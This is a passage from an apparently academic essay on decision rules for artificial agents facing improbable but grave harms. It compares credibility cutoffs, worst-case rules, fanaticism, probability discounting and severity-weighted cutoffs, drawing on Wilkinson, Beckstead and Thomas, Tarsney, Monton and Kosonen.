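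A floor also mishandles the first change in the life-saving example, as it did when H3 was divided into variants. Suppose a hypothesis with credence 0.0001004 implies a loss of 1,000 points. We replace it with one at 0.0000994 that implies a loss of 10,000 points and another at 0.000001 that implies a loss of 999. The danger is as likely as before and nearly always ten times worse, but neither new hypothesis passes a floor of 0.0001, so the agent now ignores the danger.

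### Protection and domination

We can state the conflict without a chain. Suppose an action gains g points on every hypothesis except one, on which it loses L. The agent's credence in that one hypothesis is w, and doing nothing scores 0 on every hypothesis. A designer who wants full protection against grave harms and full resistance to domination wants both of the following.

- **Protection:** for every w above 0, there is a loss L so great that the agent does nothing.
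- **No domination:** there is a credence w* above 0 such that, for every w below w*, the agent acts however great L is.

Now let w be half of w*. Protection implies that some loss is great enough to stop the agent at that credence, but freedom from domination implies that no loss is, so the two demands contradict each other. The proof does not rely on averages, worst cases or transitivity, so no decision rule can meet both demands.

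In the running example, a designer can still admit H3 and exclude H4, because they are two particular hypotheses with different credences. The contradiction arises when she wants protection from every grave-harm hypothesis, however improbable.

The designer can restore consistency by limiting protection to credences of at least w*. An agent that drops every hypothesis below w* and averages over the rest then meets both demands. If w* is 0.0001 and g is 10, a hypothesis at exactly w* stops the agent when the loss is above 99,990 points. At a credence of 0.0000999, no loss stops it. This is timidity again, and a cleverer rule would not remove it. As long as lower credence never makes the agent more cautious, a single boundary separates the credences at which a large enough loss stops the agent from those at which no loss does. The designer could make a hypothesis's influence fade gradually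 as its credence falls, but a large enough loss can still stop the agent while any influence remains, so the boundary is wherever the influence reaches zero.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for giving up resistance to domination. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson concludes that the research is better, however tiny the chance.

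He knows that most people find this absurd, but he doubts their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson's positive case starts from a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, without assuming that we should average. The principle is that, for some fixed fraction r less than 1, we can always reduce the probability of a prize from p to r × p and compensate with a larger prize. Together with transitivity, this produces the chain and then fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that some readers will find it easier to reject Minimal Trade-Offs than to accept fanaticism.

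Barrett rejects the step-by-step argument. He accepts a slightly lower chance of a far larger prize only when both probabilities are large enough to matter, and he thinks the boundary between negligible and serious probabilities is vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but we do not conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, cutting a serious probability by 1 per cent never seems to make it negligible, so every step in the chain looks sound even though the conclusion is false. He thinks a vague boundary also explains our intuitions better than fanaticism does, because we readily accept such trades when both chances are substantial but refuse to exchange a substantial chance for a negligible one. He considers it ridiculous to set a precise boundary, such as the 1 in 144,768 that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785.

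This is a good answer for a person, but a program needs an exact number. The designer can choose one from the vague region, much as a legislature sets an exact voting age without believing that people mature overnight. She can then defend having a cutoff, and even its arbitrary position, but her agent will still refuse in case 916 and act in case 917.

### The dilemma over scale

Wilkinson's next argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Suppose that a tiny probability e of a prize, however large, is never better than a guaranteed gain of 100 points. We can then ask whether a probability e of a large enough prize is better than some smaller guaranteed gain, such as 1 point.

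If it is, we can multiply every value in that choice by 100. The certain gain becomes 100 points, which no prize at e can beat, so the ranking changes. This violates what Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values by the same positive number should not change which option is better.

If no prize at probability e is better than even a tiny certain gain, Scale Independence is not violated. But then there are two probabilities between e and 1, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial gain at the higher one. Wilkinson calls this sensitivity absurd. He adds that it would be unworkable in practice, because nobody knows probabilities precisely enough to tell which side of the gap a given probability is on.

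Limiting how bad a score can be violates Scale Independence. Suppose no score in the running example can go below −5,000. The averages are then about 4.8 for Bold and 5.9 for Modest, so the agent chooses Modest. If we multiply all the original scores by ten but keep the limit at −5,000, the averages become about 93 for Bold and 59 for Modest, and the agent chooses Bold.

A credibility cutoff doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the credences or the admitted set, and it preserves the order of both the averages and the worst scores. Wilkinson himself notes that ignoring low probabilities avoids scale dependence. The drawback is the cutoff's extreme sensitivity, which appears between cases 916 and 917. Barrett again replies that the boundary is vague.

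Fanatics seem to be sensitive too, since they treat a probability of zero very differently from a tiny one. Wilkinson answers that zero differs in kind from any positive probability, while two nearby positive probabilities differ only in degree. This answer is less convincing for an artificial agent. The agent may give a strange hypothesis a credence of 10⁻³⁰ rather than zero only because a programmer included it in the list of hypotheses, and if the stakes are large enough, that choice determines everything a fanatical agent does.

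Fanaticism has other problems. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble that gives one prize with probability 1/2, a second with probability 1/4, a third with probability 1/8 and so on. The prizes can be large enough that a reckless person prefers the small chance of each one to the certainty of the one before. She then prefers the whole gamble to every prize it can give, so she would regret playing whatever she won. She would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite payoffs are impossible but still spend nearly all their resources looking for one instead of building a utopia.

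### Lives the agent cannot affect

Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let irrelevant facts influence them. Barrett gives a compact version of this argument with five equally likely states. A gamble saves 1,000 lives in one state, and a safe option saves one life in every state. Some lives also exist elsewhere, whatever the agent does. With more states, the construction also works for chances smaller than one in five.

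| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble, total | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option, total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both totals have the same chances of being 1, 2, 3 or 4. In the remaining fifth of cases, the gamble gives 1,000 and the safe option gives 5. Anyone who cares only about how likely each total is must therefore prefer the gamble. A person who would choose the safe option if there were no lives elsewhere has to switch to the gamble because of lives she can't affect. In Wilkinson's version, her choice depends on her uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt.

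Barrett replies that fanatics have the same difficulty. He cites a proof by Russell that, when value is unlimited, nobody can always ignore unaffected lives and also always rank options by how likely each total is. Barrett leans towards considering only the difference an action makes, which means ignoring unaffected lives. The running example does the same by scoring each option against what happens if the agent does nothing. But such an agent may choose the safe option in the table even though it is worse when options are ranked by how likely each total is.

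### Uncertainty between moral theories

Beckstead and Thomas also consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is true. They assume that each theory ranks risky options by their average utility, and that the agent does so too, on a utility scale of its own. They also assume that the agent prefers A to B if every theory in which it has some credence rates A at least as highly as B and at least one rates it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities,

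u = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

with every weight above zero. If one theory puts no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, except in unusual cases where theories cancel each other out. An agent with any credence at all in a reckless theory must therefore be reckless itself. Beckstead and Thomas think we should have some credence in such theories, since many standard ones, including the usual forms of utilitarianism, put no limit on value. They add that we could treat this result as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty. Someone who simply follows the theory she finds most credible avoids it.

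An agent with a credibility cutoff avoids the theorem by rejecting the assumption about agreement. A theory outside the admitted set has no influence, even when all the other theories are indifferent. But this helps only if the reckless theory is improbable. Suppose H1, with its credence of 0.9, is reckless. Any cutoff admits it, and on H1 a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough catastrophe can give an action a terrible score. To ignore unlikely events that matter enormously on a likely theory, the agent would need another cutoff for the probabilities of outcomes.

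Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can resist small chances in every situation without giving up something very plausible. His argument needs only a minimal dominance principle, the assumption that any outcome could be better or worse, and the requirement that preferences do not run in a circle. An example shows how a circle can arise. Suppose an agent always accepts a certain gain of 1 point, even if it comes with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a huge loss. There are 1,000 equally likely states, with scores from 0 to 999. We add 1 point to every state and then take 1,000 points from the state that has reached 1,000. The agent considers this an improvement, although it only moves the same scores along by one state. After 1,000 such improvements, every state has its original score.

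An agent with a fixed set of admitted hypotheses avoids this cycle because it compares all its options by the same average or the same minimum. But the cutoff does not stop small changes in probability from determining its choices. If human extinction is an enormous loss on a credible hypothesis, reducing the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9999 per cent may outweigh everything else the agent could do.

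### How much applies to the worst-case rule

Beckstead and Thomas's step-by-step argument involves trading a payoff's size against its probability. A worst-case agent makes no such trades among the hypotheses it admits, so only part of the argument applies to it.

The contradiction between protection and resistance to domination still fully applies to a worst-case agent, because it depends only on whether the agent acts. The agent's behavior also changes more abruptly at the cutoff, since any loss, however small, stops it if the hypothesis is just above the cutoff, but even an enormous loss doesn't if the hypothesis is just below.

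Above the cutoff, the worst-case agent agrees that each case in the harm chain is worse than the one before, but only because the loss is larger. It doesn't weigh the tenfold loss against the 1 per cent cut in credence, so it would rank the cases the same way if the loss grew by 1 point and the credence fell by half.

Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this agent, because the agent does not average across theories. But a theory that passes the cutoff and is reckless about harms can still determine the choice by giving an action the lowest score.

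The chain for gains usually stops at the first trade. If the agent admits the hypothesis on which the ten-year ticket fails, the worst result of trading is no extra life, so it keeps its certain year however many years the devil offers. Barrett's defence doesn't cover this kind of timidity, because he thinks a large enough prize does make up for a slight cut in probability when both probabilities are far from negligible, as 1 and 0.99 are.

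A high floor can have the opposite effect. Suppose the floor is 0.02 and the agent considers the first 389 trades together, with a separate hypothesis for each point at which the tickets might stop working. The most credible of these failures has a credence of 0.01, so the agent ignores them all. The only hypothesis above the floor is that every ticket works, which has a credence of about 0.02005. The agent therefore chooses the ticket for 10³⁸⁹ years, although it is 98 per cent sure that this ticket will fail. With a mass cutoff of 0.95, it would take into account the hypothesis that the tickets fail at the first trade, and would keep its certain year.

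## Ignoring small probabilities without ignoring too much

Someone who would rather be timid than fanatical must still specify which probabilities to ignore and how to treat the rest. Philosophers have worked this out mainly for gambles, where she ignores improbable outcomes. With a credibility cutoff, she ignores improbable hypotheses instead, which removes some of the difficulties and makes others worse.

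### Monton's case for ignoring them

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. One of his examples is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. Each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the average prize, so the average is infinite, and a player who maximizes her average winnings would pay everything she owns for one game. Her chance of winning more than $1,000 is 1 in 512, so she would almost certainly end up poor, which Monton considers needless.

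People often defend maximizing the average by saying that good and bad luck even out over many gambles, but a one-in-a-quadrillion chance does not come up often enough in one life for that to happen. According to Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Monton discounts small probabilities because he thinks that we live only once and that maximizing the average does not take seriously how that one life actually goes.

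Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of flipping 50 tails in a row, which makes the St. Petersburg game worth about $50. The French naturalist Buffon used 1 in 10,000, which was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. The two differ by a factor of 200 billion. If the agent in the running example uses Buffon's threshold as a floor, it considers H3 but ignores H4, and so chooses Modest. With Monton's threshold, it considers both and does nothing.

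Monton thinks each person can set her own threshold. Kosonen finds this reasonable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which gambles are really better. A designer whose agent affects other people has the same difficulty.

### Three procedures and two gambles

Two gambles show how the procedures differ. The first is a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, in which ticket 1 wins 1 point, ticket 2 wins 2 points and so on. Every outcome is improbable, but it would be silly to ignore them all. The second is an action that gains 10 points, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000,000 instead. This is the kind of remote catastrophe that people who discount small probabilities want to ignore.

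In naive discounting, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold t, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates the expected value.

In tail discounting, the agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, removes a share t of the probability from each end, and averages what is left. An improbable outcome still counts if it falls in the middle of the ranking.

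Tarsney describes a third procedure, quantile discounting, which compares two options directly. The agent again lines up each option's outcomes from worst to best. The outcome at position 0.5 is the median, the one at position 0.75 is better than about three-quarters of the possibilities, and so on. The agent prefers X to Y if

- Y has the better outcome at no more than a share t of the positions, and
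- X has the better outcome at a share u of them or more,

where u is a second threshold, no higher than 1 − t. The size of the differences does not matter. In the table, t is 0.0001 unless stated otherwise, and u is 0.5.

| Procedure | Million-ticket lottery | One-in-a-million catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | About 500,000 | About −90 |
| Naive discounting | No value, because no outcome is left | 10 |
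| Naive discounting, t = 0.000001 | About 500,000 | About −90 |
| Tail discounting | About 500,000 | 10 |
| Quantile discounting | Better than a certain 10 points | Better than doing nothing |

Naive discounting cannot give the intended answer for both gambles, because each lottery ticket is exactly as probable as the catastrophe. Tail discounting and quantile discounting both avoid this problem. Tail discounting removes the whole catastrophe, but it removes 100 tickets from each end of the lottery, so the lottery's average stays the same. Under quantile discounting, a guaranteed 10 points is better than the lottery only at the positions of the nine lowest tickets.

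Naive discounting has another fault, which Kosonen illustrates with a threshold of 0.03. One gamble pays $10 with probability 0.50, $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. An improved version raises the prize from $10 to $100 in a case with probability 0.01, so it pays $10 with probability 0.49 and $100 with probability 0.02. Both chances of winning $100 are below the threshold, so the agent ignores them and rescales the remaining probabilities. This makes the original gamble worth about $5.05 and the improved one $5.00, so the agent prefers the original, even though it never pays more than the improved one and sometimes pays less. Tail discounting gives the two gambles the same value, and the agent can break the tie by comparing their ordinary expected values.

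### Cibinel's dilemma

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) also starts from lotteries whose outcomes are all improbable. Someone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones she may ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts itself or produces cyclic preferences.

Tail discounting, one of the procedures Cibinel has in mind, is like a credibility cutoff in that it lets a small change in an already substantial probability decide a choice. Tarsney points out that this can make it fanatical. Suppose an agent faces a 50 per cent chance of losing 100,000,000 points, and can either lower that chance by one in a million or take a certain 10 points. Because the loss has half the probability, cutting 0.0001 off each end of the distribution hardly affects it. The agent values the reduction at about 100 points and gives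 up the certain 10. If the loss were a trillion points, it would give up as much as a million points for the same reduction. Yet it would give up no points to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss, and would choose to eliminate it only to break a tie.

Tarsney thinks most real decisions resemble the 50 per cent case. A voter's candidate usually has a fair chance of winning anyway, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, Kosonen points out that in Pascal's mugging, if Pascal already has a substantial chance of an equally good outcome, such as going to heaven, the mugger's prize is no longer in the tail, and Pascal may have to pay.

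An agent could instead compare each outcome with the most probable one, much as Occam's window does with models. Every ticket in the lottery would then count. But suppose the gain from the risky action varies slightly, with 999,999 equally likely values close to 10 points. The catastrophe is now as probable as any other outcome, so it counts too, and the agent refuses to act, although it would have acted if the gain had been exactly 10.

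The circularity arises when the agent tries to avoid such irrelevant detail by merging the possibilities that make no difference to its choice. Kosonen's example uses prizes, and reversing the signs makes it about harms. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any group of numbers with a probability below 0.02.

| Action | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
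| A | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| B | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| C | −1,000 | −1 | −1 |

- Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 have the same effect, so the agent merges them. Together they reach 0.02 and count. A averages −20, and the agent prefers B.
- Between B and C, number 1 stands alone at 0.01, so the agent ignores it. C then loses 1 point and B loses 10, and the agent prefers C.
- Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 have different effects, so the agent ignores each of them. A then loses nothing, and the agent prefers A.

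The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. It can avoid this cycle by considering all three actions together. It then ignores numbers 1 and 2 and chooses A. But if C becomes unavailable, it switches from A to B, even though it would not have chosen C.

Quantile discounting is not fanatical in the 50 per cent case. Lowering the chance of the loss by one in a million gives a better outcome at only a millionth of the positions, so the agent takes the certain 10 points however large the loss is. But quantile discounting leads to the kind of circle described in the previous section, in which a series of apparent improvements gains nothing. Here, with four equally likely states, t at 0.25 and u at 0.75, the series ends in a certain loss.

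| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After trade 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade gains a point in three states and loses four points in the fourth. The agent accepts all four trades and goes from a guaranteed 5 points to a guaranteed 4. If t were 0.0001, the chain would need 10,000 trades. Tarsney thinks this length makes the problem less serious, since few people will ever face such a sequence, but that is less reassuring for a program that makes thousands of choices a day.

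He also describes an agent that stops before the loss is certain. At first, its only preference is for the start over the finish. Whenever it makes a trade, it commits to ranking what it took at least as high as what it gave up. After three trades, it therefore ranks its current position at least as high as the start. Since it prefers the start to the finish, it refuses the fourth trade. This avoids a certain loss, but the agent has still exchanged a certain 5 points for a gamble that averages 4.25. It also has to remember every trade it has made.

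### Paying to lose a way out

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that agents that discount small probabilities can be exploited by a money pump even if their preferences are not cyclic. A money pump is a series of offers, each of which the agent accepts by its own standards, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free.

Her thesis gives an example with a threshold of 0.02. The agent holds a contract that pays $1 with probability 0.98. With probability 0.02, it leads instead to a coin toss that pays $1 on heads and costs $1,000,000 on tails. If the contract leads to the toss, the agent may cancel the toss and receive nothing.

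1. The overall chance of losing the million is 0.01, which is below the threshold. If the agent could be sure of never cancelling, it would ignore the loss and value the contract at $1.
2. The agent knows that it would cancel, because by then the chance of the loss would be one half. The contract it really has therefore pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing, which makes it worth 98 cents.
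3. Someone offers to take away the right to cancel, for a fee of one cent. The agent values the result at 99 cents and accepts.

In every case, the agent is one cent poorer than if it had refused the offer and never cancelled. It has also paid to give up its only protection against a million-dollar loss, and would have done so even if the loss had been a trillion dollars. Kosonen shows that tail discounting leads to the same preferences with a threshold of 0.01.

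The underlying fault is that an agent can ignore a loss when evaluating the whole contract but take it seriously when evaluating one branch. Expected utility theory rules this out with the Independence axiom. If X is better than Y, then a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, other things being equal. The agent here violates Independence because it prefers cancelling to tossing the coin, but prefers a 2 per cent chance of tossing it to a 2 per cent chance of cancelling.

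### Plans that might prevent the loss

The agent could avoid this pump by never thinking ahead. It would then value the contract at $1 and keep its cent. But suppose the agent starts with a contract that pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing. Because the agent ignores the loss, someone can sell it the coin toss for a cent and then let it cancel if the toss comes up. The agent ends with the contract it started with and one cent less.

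An agent that takes gambles one at a time can also end up pursuing the small chances it means to ignore. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is just below 0.01. The agent accepts a 1 per cent chance of $10, at the risk of a cent. If it wins, it accepts a 1 per cent chance of $10,000 at the risk of $10, and if it wins again, a 1 per cent chance of $10,000,000 at the risk of $10,000. Its chance of winning all three is one in a million, far below its threshold, and further gambles of this kind would make the chance of winning them all even smaller.

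The agent might instead choose a plan at the start and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. It would plan never to cancel and refuse to pay the cent. But keeping to the plan means accepting an even chance of losing a million dollars to win one, when it could walk away. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory would recommend this. We can make the loss as large as we like and its probability on the bad branch almost 1, since 0.02 multiplied by anything less than 1 is still below the threshold.

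Under a different policy, called self-regulation, the agent avoids any step that may lead it to follow a plan it would not have picked from the full list of plans at the start. In the contract example, it would have picked keeping the contract and never cancelling. Selling the right to cancel leads to a worse plan, and so does keeping that right, because the agent will use it. The policy therefore doesn't help the agent choose between the two.

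The agent could refuse to pay for anything it can keep for free. This rule blocks the one-cent sale, but a seller can get around it by slightly changing the probabilities in the new contract. The rule then does not apply, because the agent is buying something slightly different from what it already has, and it pays almost the same price and gets almost nothing in return.

Kosonen considers the reply that the agent loses nothing it could have had, because it was always going to cancel, so the contract without cancellation was never available to it for free. She answers that the agent's own preferences made that contract unavailable, and the argument is a criticism of those preferences. But she also notes that agents who put no limit on value and never discount small probabilities can be money-pumped too, so the argument does not give fanaticism a clear advantage.

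### From outcomes to hypotheses

A worst-case rule with a floor ignores hypotheses whose credibility is too low, just as naive discounting ignores outcomes whose probability is too low. This is why the rule has two faults noted earlier. The floor can leave the agent with no hypotheses, and splitting one hypothesis into variants can change the agent's choice.

A credibility floor avoids a fault of naive discounting, which can lower a gamble's value when the gamble is improved. Naive discounting can drop different outcomes from different gambles. A floor drops the same hypotheses for every action, so if one action scores at least as high as another on every hypothesis, its worst score among the remaining hypotheses is also at least as high.

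This advantage depends on keeping the list of hypotheses fixed. One suggested repair for splitting was to merge hypotheses that give every action the same score. If "every action" means only the actions now on offer, the merged groups change from one choice to the next, and the preferences can form Kosonen's circle again. For example, if the numbers from 1 to 100 are hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.01, and the floor is 0.02, the worst-case rule also prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. To be safe, a designer should merge two hypotheses only if they give the same score to every action the agent might ever have available, and few hypotheses will.

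Kosonen notes that agents who violate Independence sometimes avoid free information. This is more worrying than the money pump because, for an agent with a credibility cutoff, the information may be evidence about harm.

Suppose an action gains 1 point unless a certain grave-harm hypothesis is true, in which case it loses a million. The agent's credence in the hypothesis is 0.01 and its floor is 0.02. A free report is about to arrive. There is a 2 per cent chance that the report will be worrying and raise the agent's credence to 0.5. Otherwise, it will be reassuring and lower the credence to 0.

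| | Act now | Wait for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the floor | 1 | About 0.99 |
| Average over both hypotheses | About −9,999 | 0.98 |

With the floor, the agent considers only the harmless hypothesis. On that hypothesis, there is about a 1 per cent chance of a worrying report, which would be a false alarm. The agent knows that a false alarm would make it stop, so it prefers to act before the report arrives. It would sacrifice up to about 0.01 points to avoid seeing the report. A mass cutoff of 0.98 or a relative cutoff of 0.02 has the same effect. An agent that averages over both hypotheses would wait.

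This happens only if the agent predicts how evidence will change its admitted set and judges the result by its current set. An agent that did not look ahead this way would have no reason to avoid the report, but also no reason to wait for it.

### Many ignored harms

Several improbable harms can together be quite probable. Suppose a large project might do grave harm in any of 1,000 unrelated ways that most accounts of value overlook, perhaps by destroying a colony of insects that can suffer or a place that has a value of its own. If the agent's credence in each harm is 1 in 10,000 and the harms are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

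1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. Any cutoff above 1 in 10,000 excludes every one of them if the agent considers them singly.

Several independent harms can be real at once, so they are not rival hypotheses. A complete value hypothesis has to say which of the 1,000 are real. The hypothesis that none is real has a credence of about 0.905. Each hypothesis on which exactly one is real has a credence of about 0.00009, and each combination of two or more is far less credible. With a floor of 0.0001, the agent therefore admits only the hypothesis that none is real, and goes ahead as if it were certain.

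A mass cutoff of 0.95 does better because 0.905 is below it, so the agent must also admit 500 of the single-harm hypotheses. These are all equally credible, so an arbitrary ordering determines which 500 harms the agent guards against. That is enough to make it refuse a project that risks all 1,000 harms, but whether it refuses a project that risks only one may depend on the ordering.

Kosonen describes a similar case in which the risks fall on different people. Someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If we consider each person separately and ignore that risk, the shot seems good for everyone. Kosonen concludes that someone who discounts small probabilities cannot always choose what looks better for each person, or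 she would permit terrible injuries for trivial benefits.

For a single action, the agent can add up the credence of every hypothesis on which that action does grave harm, as the earlier section on cutoffs suggested. The total for the large project is 9.5 per cent, which exceeds any sensible floor. This fails if the agent divides the project into 1,000 actions, each with its own possible harm. The total for each action is 1 in 10,000, which is below a floor of 1 in 1,000, so the agent carries out all of them.

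### Judging the whole policy

Monton and the philosopher Smith, who also defends discounting, reply to cases like this that we should judge relevantly similar choices together. An agent that considers the 1,000 actions as one policy sees a 9.5 per cent chance of grave harm and takes it into account. With 10,000 such actions, the chance is about 63 per cent. Judging the policy as a whole works for independent harms, provided the agent combines the chances of harm instead of applying the floor to each hypothesis.

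The agent then has to decide which choices belong to the policy. If it has already taken 999 of the actions, the last one adds only a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, as the first did. An agent that counts its past actions may refuse the last one, while an otherwise identical agent that has just been switched on would accept it. Other agents' choices raise the same question. Kosonen gives the example of a donor whose $10,000 gift to AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion. If a million donors each ignore a chance that small, none of them gives, even if their gifts together would have lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

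Evaluating choices as a group can also bring back some of the small chances that discounting was meant to remove. In Bostrom's example, Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver the promised prize. If Pascal ignores chances below one in a trillion, he will refuse to pay. But if he expects to meet 20,000 such muggers, each with the same independent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is about two in a trillion. If he evaluates paying all of them as a single policy, he can no longer ignore that chance, and a large enough prize would justify paying every mugger.

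Judging whole policies instead of single actions gives no protection when one improbable hypothesis about value implies that something the agent does every day is gravely wrong. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 1 in 10,000 to a hypothesis on which every use of a certain pesticide is a grave wrong. If it uses the pesticide 10,000 times, the possible wrong is 10,000 times greater, but the hypothesis is no more credible, because either all the uses are wrong or none is. An independent risk of 1 in 10,000 per use would instead have grown to 63 per cent. With a floor of 0.001, the agent therefore ignores the hypothesis for the whole policy just as it does for one use.

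The free report also shows a danger in choosing the best policy before the report arrives and then keeping to it. Of the agent's three policies, acting at once and waiting but then acting regardless of the report both score 1, while waiting and stopping if the report is worrying scores about 0.99. The agent may therefore commit to acting even after its credence in the grave-harm hypothesis has risen to 0.5. An agent that can revise its policy when the report arrives will stop in time, but if it foresees this revision, it would have accepted a loss to avoid seeing the report.

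## Letting the cutoff depend on how grave the harm is

A fixed floor requires the same credence for every hypothesis, whether the harm is a broken window or the end of a species. But people usually guard against grave harms even at probabilities they would ignore for small ones. We inspect a nuclear plant, for example, for faults far less likely than the ones we tolerate in a toaster. A designer might therefore lower the required credence as the harm gets worse, so that the agent ignores unlikely small harms but still considers equally unlikely grave ones.

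### Credence times severity

The simplest version multiplies the two. Let w be the agent's credence in a hypothesis and L the largest loss on that hypothesis from any available action, compared with doing nothing. The agent admits the hypothesis if

w × L ≥ k

for some constant k. H1 and H2 contain no losses, so suppose the agent also admits any hypothesis with a credence of at least 0.01.

H3 scores 0.000999 × 100,000 = 99.9, and H4 scores 0.000001 × 100,000,000 = 100. H4 therefore passes whenever H3 does.

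| k | Admitted set | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | All four | Nothing |
| 99.95 | H1, H2, H4 | Bold |
| 200 | H1, H2 | Bold |

No value of k leads the agent to choose Modest. At 99.95, the rule even admits the far-fetched hypothesis and drops the only one that counts against Bold.

The scores of H3 and H4 are close only because of the numbers in the example, but the problem is general. The product w × L is also the amount that a hypothesis subtracts from an action's average, so enormous stakes can make up for a tiny credence, as they do in Pascal's mugging. The worst-case rule makes this problem worse because it ignores credence once a hypothesis is in the set.

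In the bandit simulation by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail based on credence times harm was about as cautious as a low relative cutoff. But the simulation defined harm as the probability of an explosion, which cannot exceed 1, so it did not test enormous stakes.

### A requirement that falls more slowly

The designer could make the required credence fall more slowly than the loss grows. If a loss a hundred times larger lowers the required credence only tenfold, the test becomes w × √L ≥ k. H3 then scores about 0.316 and H4 scores 0.01, so at k = 0.1 the agent admits H3, excludes H4 and chooses Modest. With a logarithmic test, w × log₁₀ L ≥ k, the required credence falls even more slowly, and H3 scores about 0.005 and H4 scores 0.000008.

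These rules exclude H4 at its present size, but a larger loss would let it in.

| Test | Loss at which a one-in-a-million hypothesis passes |
|---|---|
| w × L ≥ 50 | 50 million |
| w × √L ≥ 0.1 | 10 billion |
| w × log₁₀ L ≥ 0.001 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

If the required credence approaches zero as the loss grows, any hypothesis with credence above zero passes the cutoff if its loss is large enough, even if that loss is finite. Yudkowsky's mugger can name a number far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in a few symbols. If the required credence does not approach zero, it has a lower limit above zero, and the agent ignores every hypothesis below that limit, however grave the harm. Letting the cutoff depend on the harm therefore leaves the conflict between protection and resistance to domination in place.

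A slow rule can still help if larger threats are much less credible. Suppose the agent's credence in a threat of size X is 1/X. With the square-root test at k = 0.1, only threats of up to 100 points pass. But credences based on simplicity fall far more slowly than 1/X, because even an enormous number can have a short description, as the mugger's number does when written with arrows. De Blanc's argument also implies that if scores have no limit, any computable requirement that approaches zero as the harm grows admits infinitely many hypotheses.

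### Capping severity

The designer could also stop counting severity above some cap C, so that the test becomes

w × (L or C, whichever is smaller) ≥ k.

With k = 50 and a cap of one million, H3 still scores 99.9 but H4 scores only 1, and the agent chooses Modest. Any cap between about 50,050 and 50 million gives the same result, since a lower cap excludes H3 and a higher one admits H4.

The cap also means that a hypothesis needs a credence of at least k/C, which is 0.00005 here, because severity never counts for more than C.

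| Loss | Required credence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00005 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |

Below the cap, this rule does what the designer wanted, since a loss of 10,000 needs a hundred times as much credence to stop the agent as a loss of a million does. Above the cap, it is an ordinary floor on credence. A hypothesis with a credence of 0.000051 can stop the agent, but one with a credence of 0.000049 can't, even if its loss is a trillion times larger.

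The designer can apply the cap only to the admission test and leave the scores unchanged. The agent can then still distinguish a terrible loss from a worse one once it has admitted a hypothesis. Capping the scores is a worse option, because the agent may then treat destroying ten cities as no worse than destroying one. Beckstead and Thomas show that, for an agent that maximizes expected value, timidity about gains is equivalent to an upper limit on how good outcomes can be, and timidity about harms is equivalent to a lower limit on how bad they can be. They are especially sceptical of the lower limit, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

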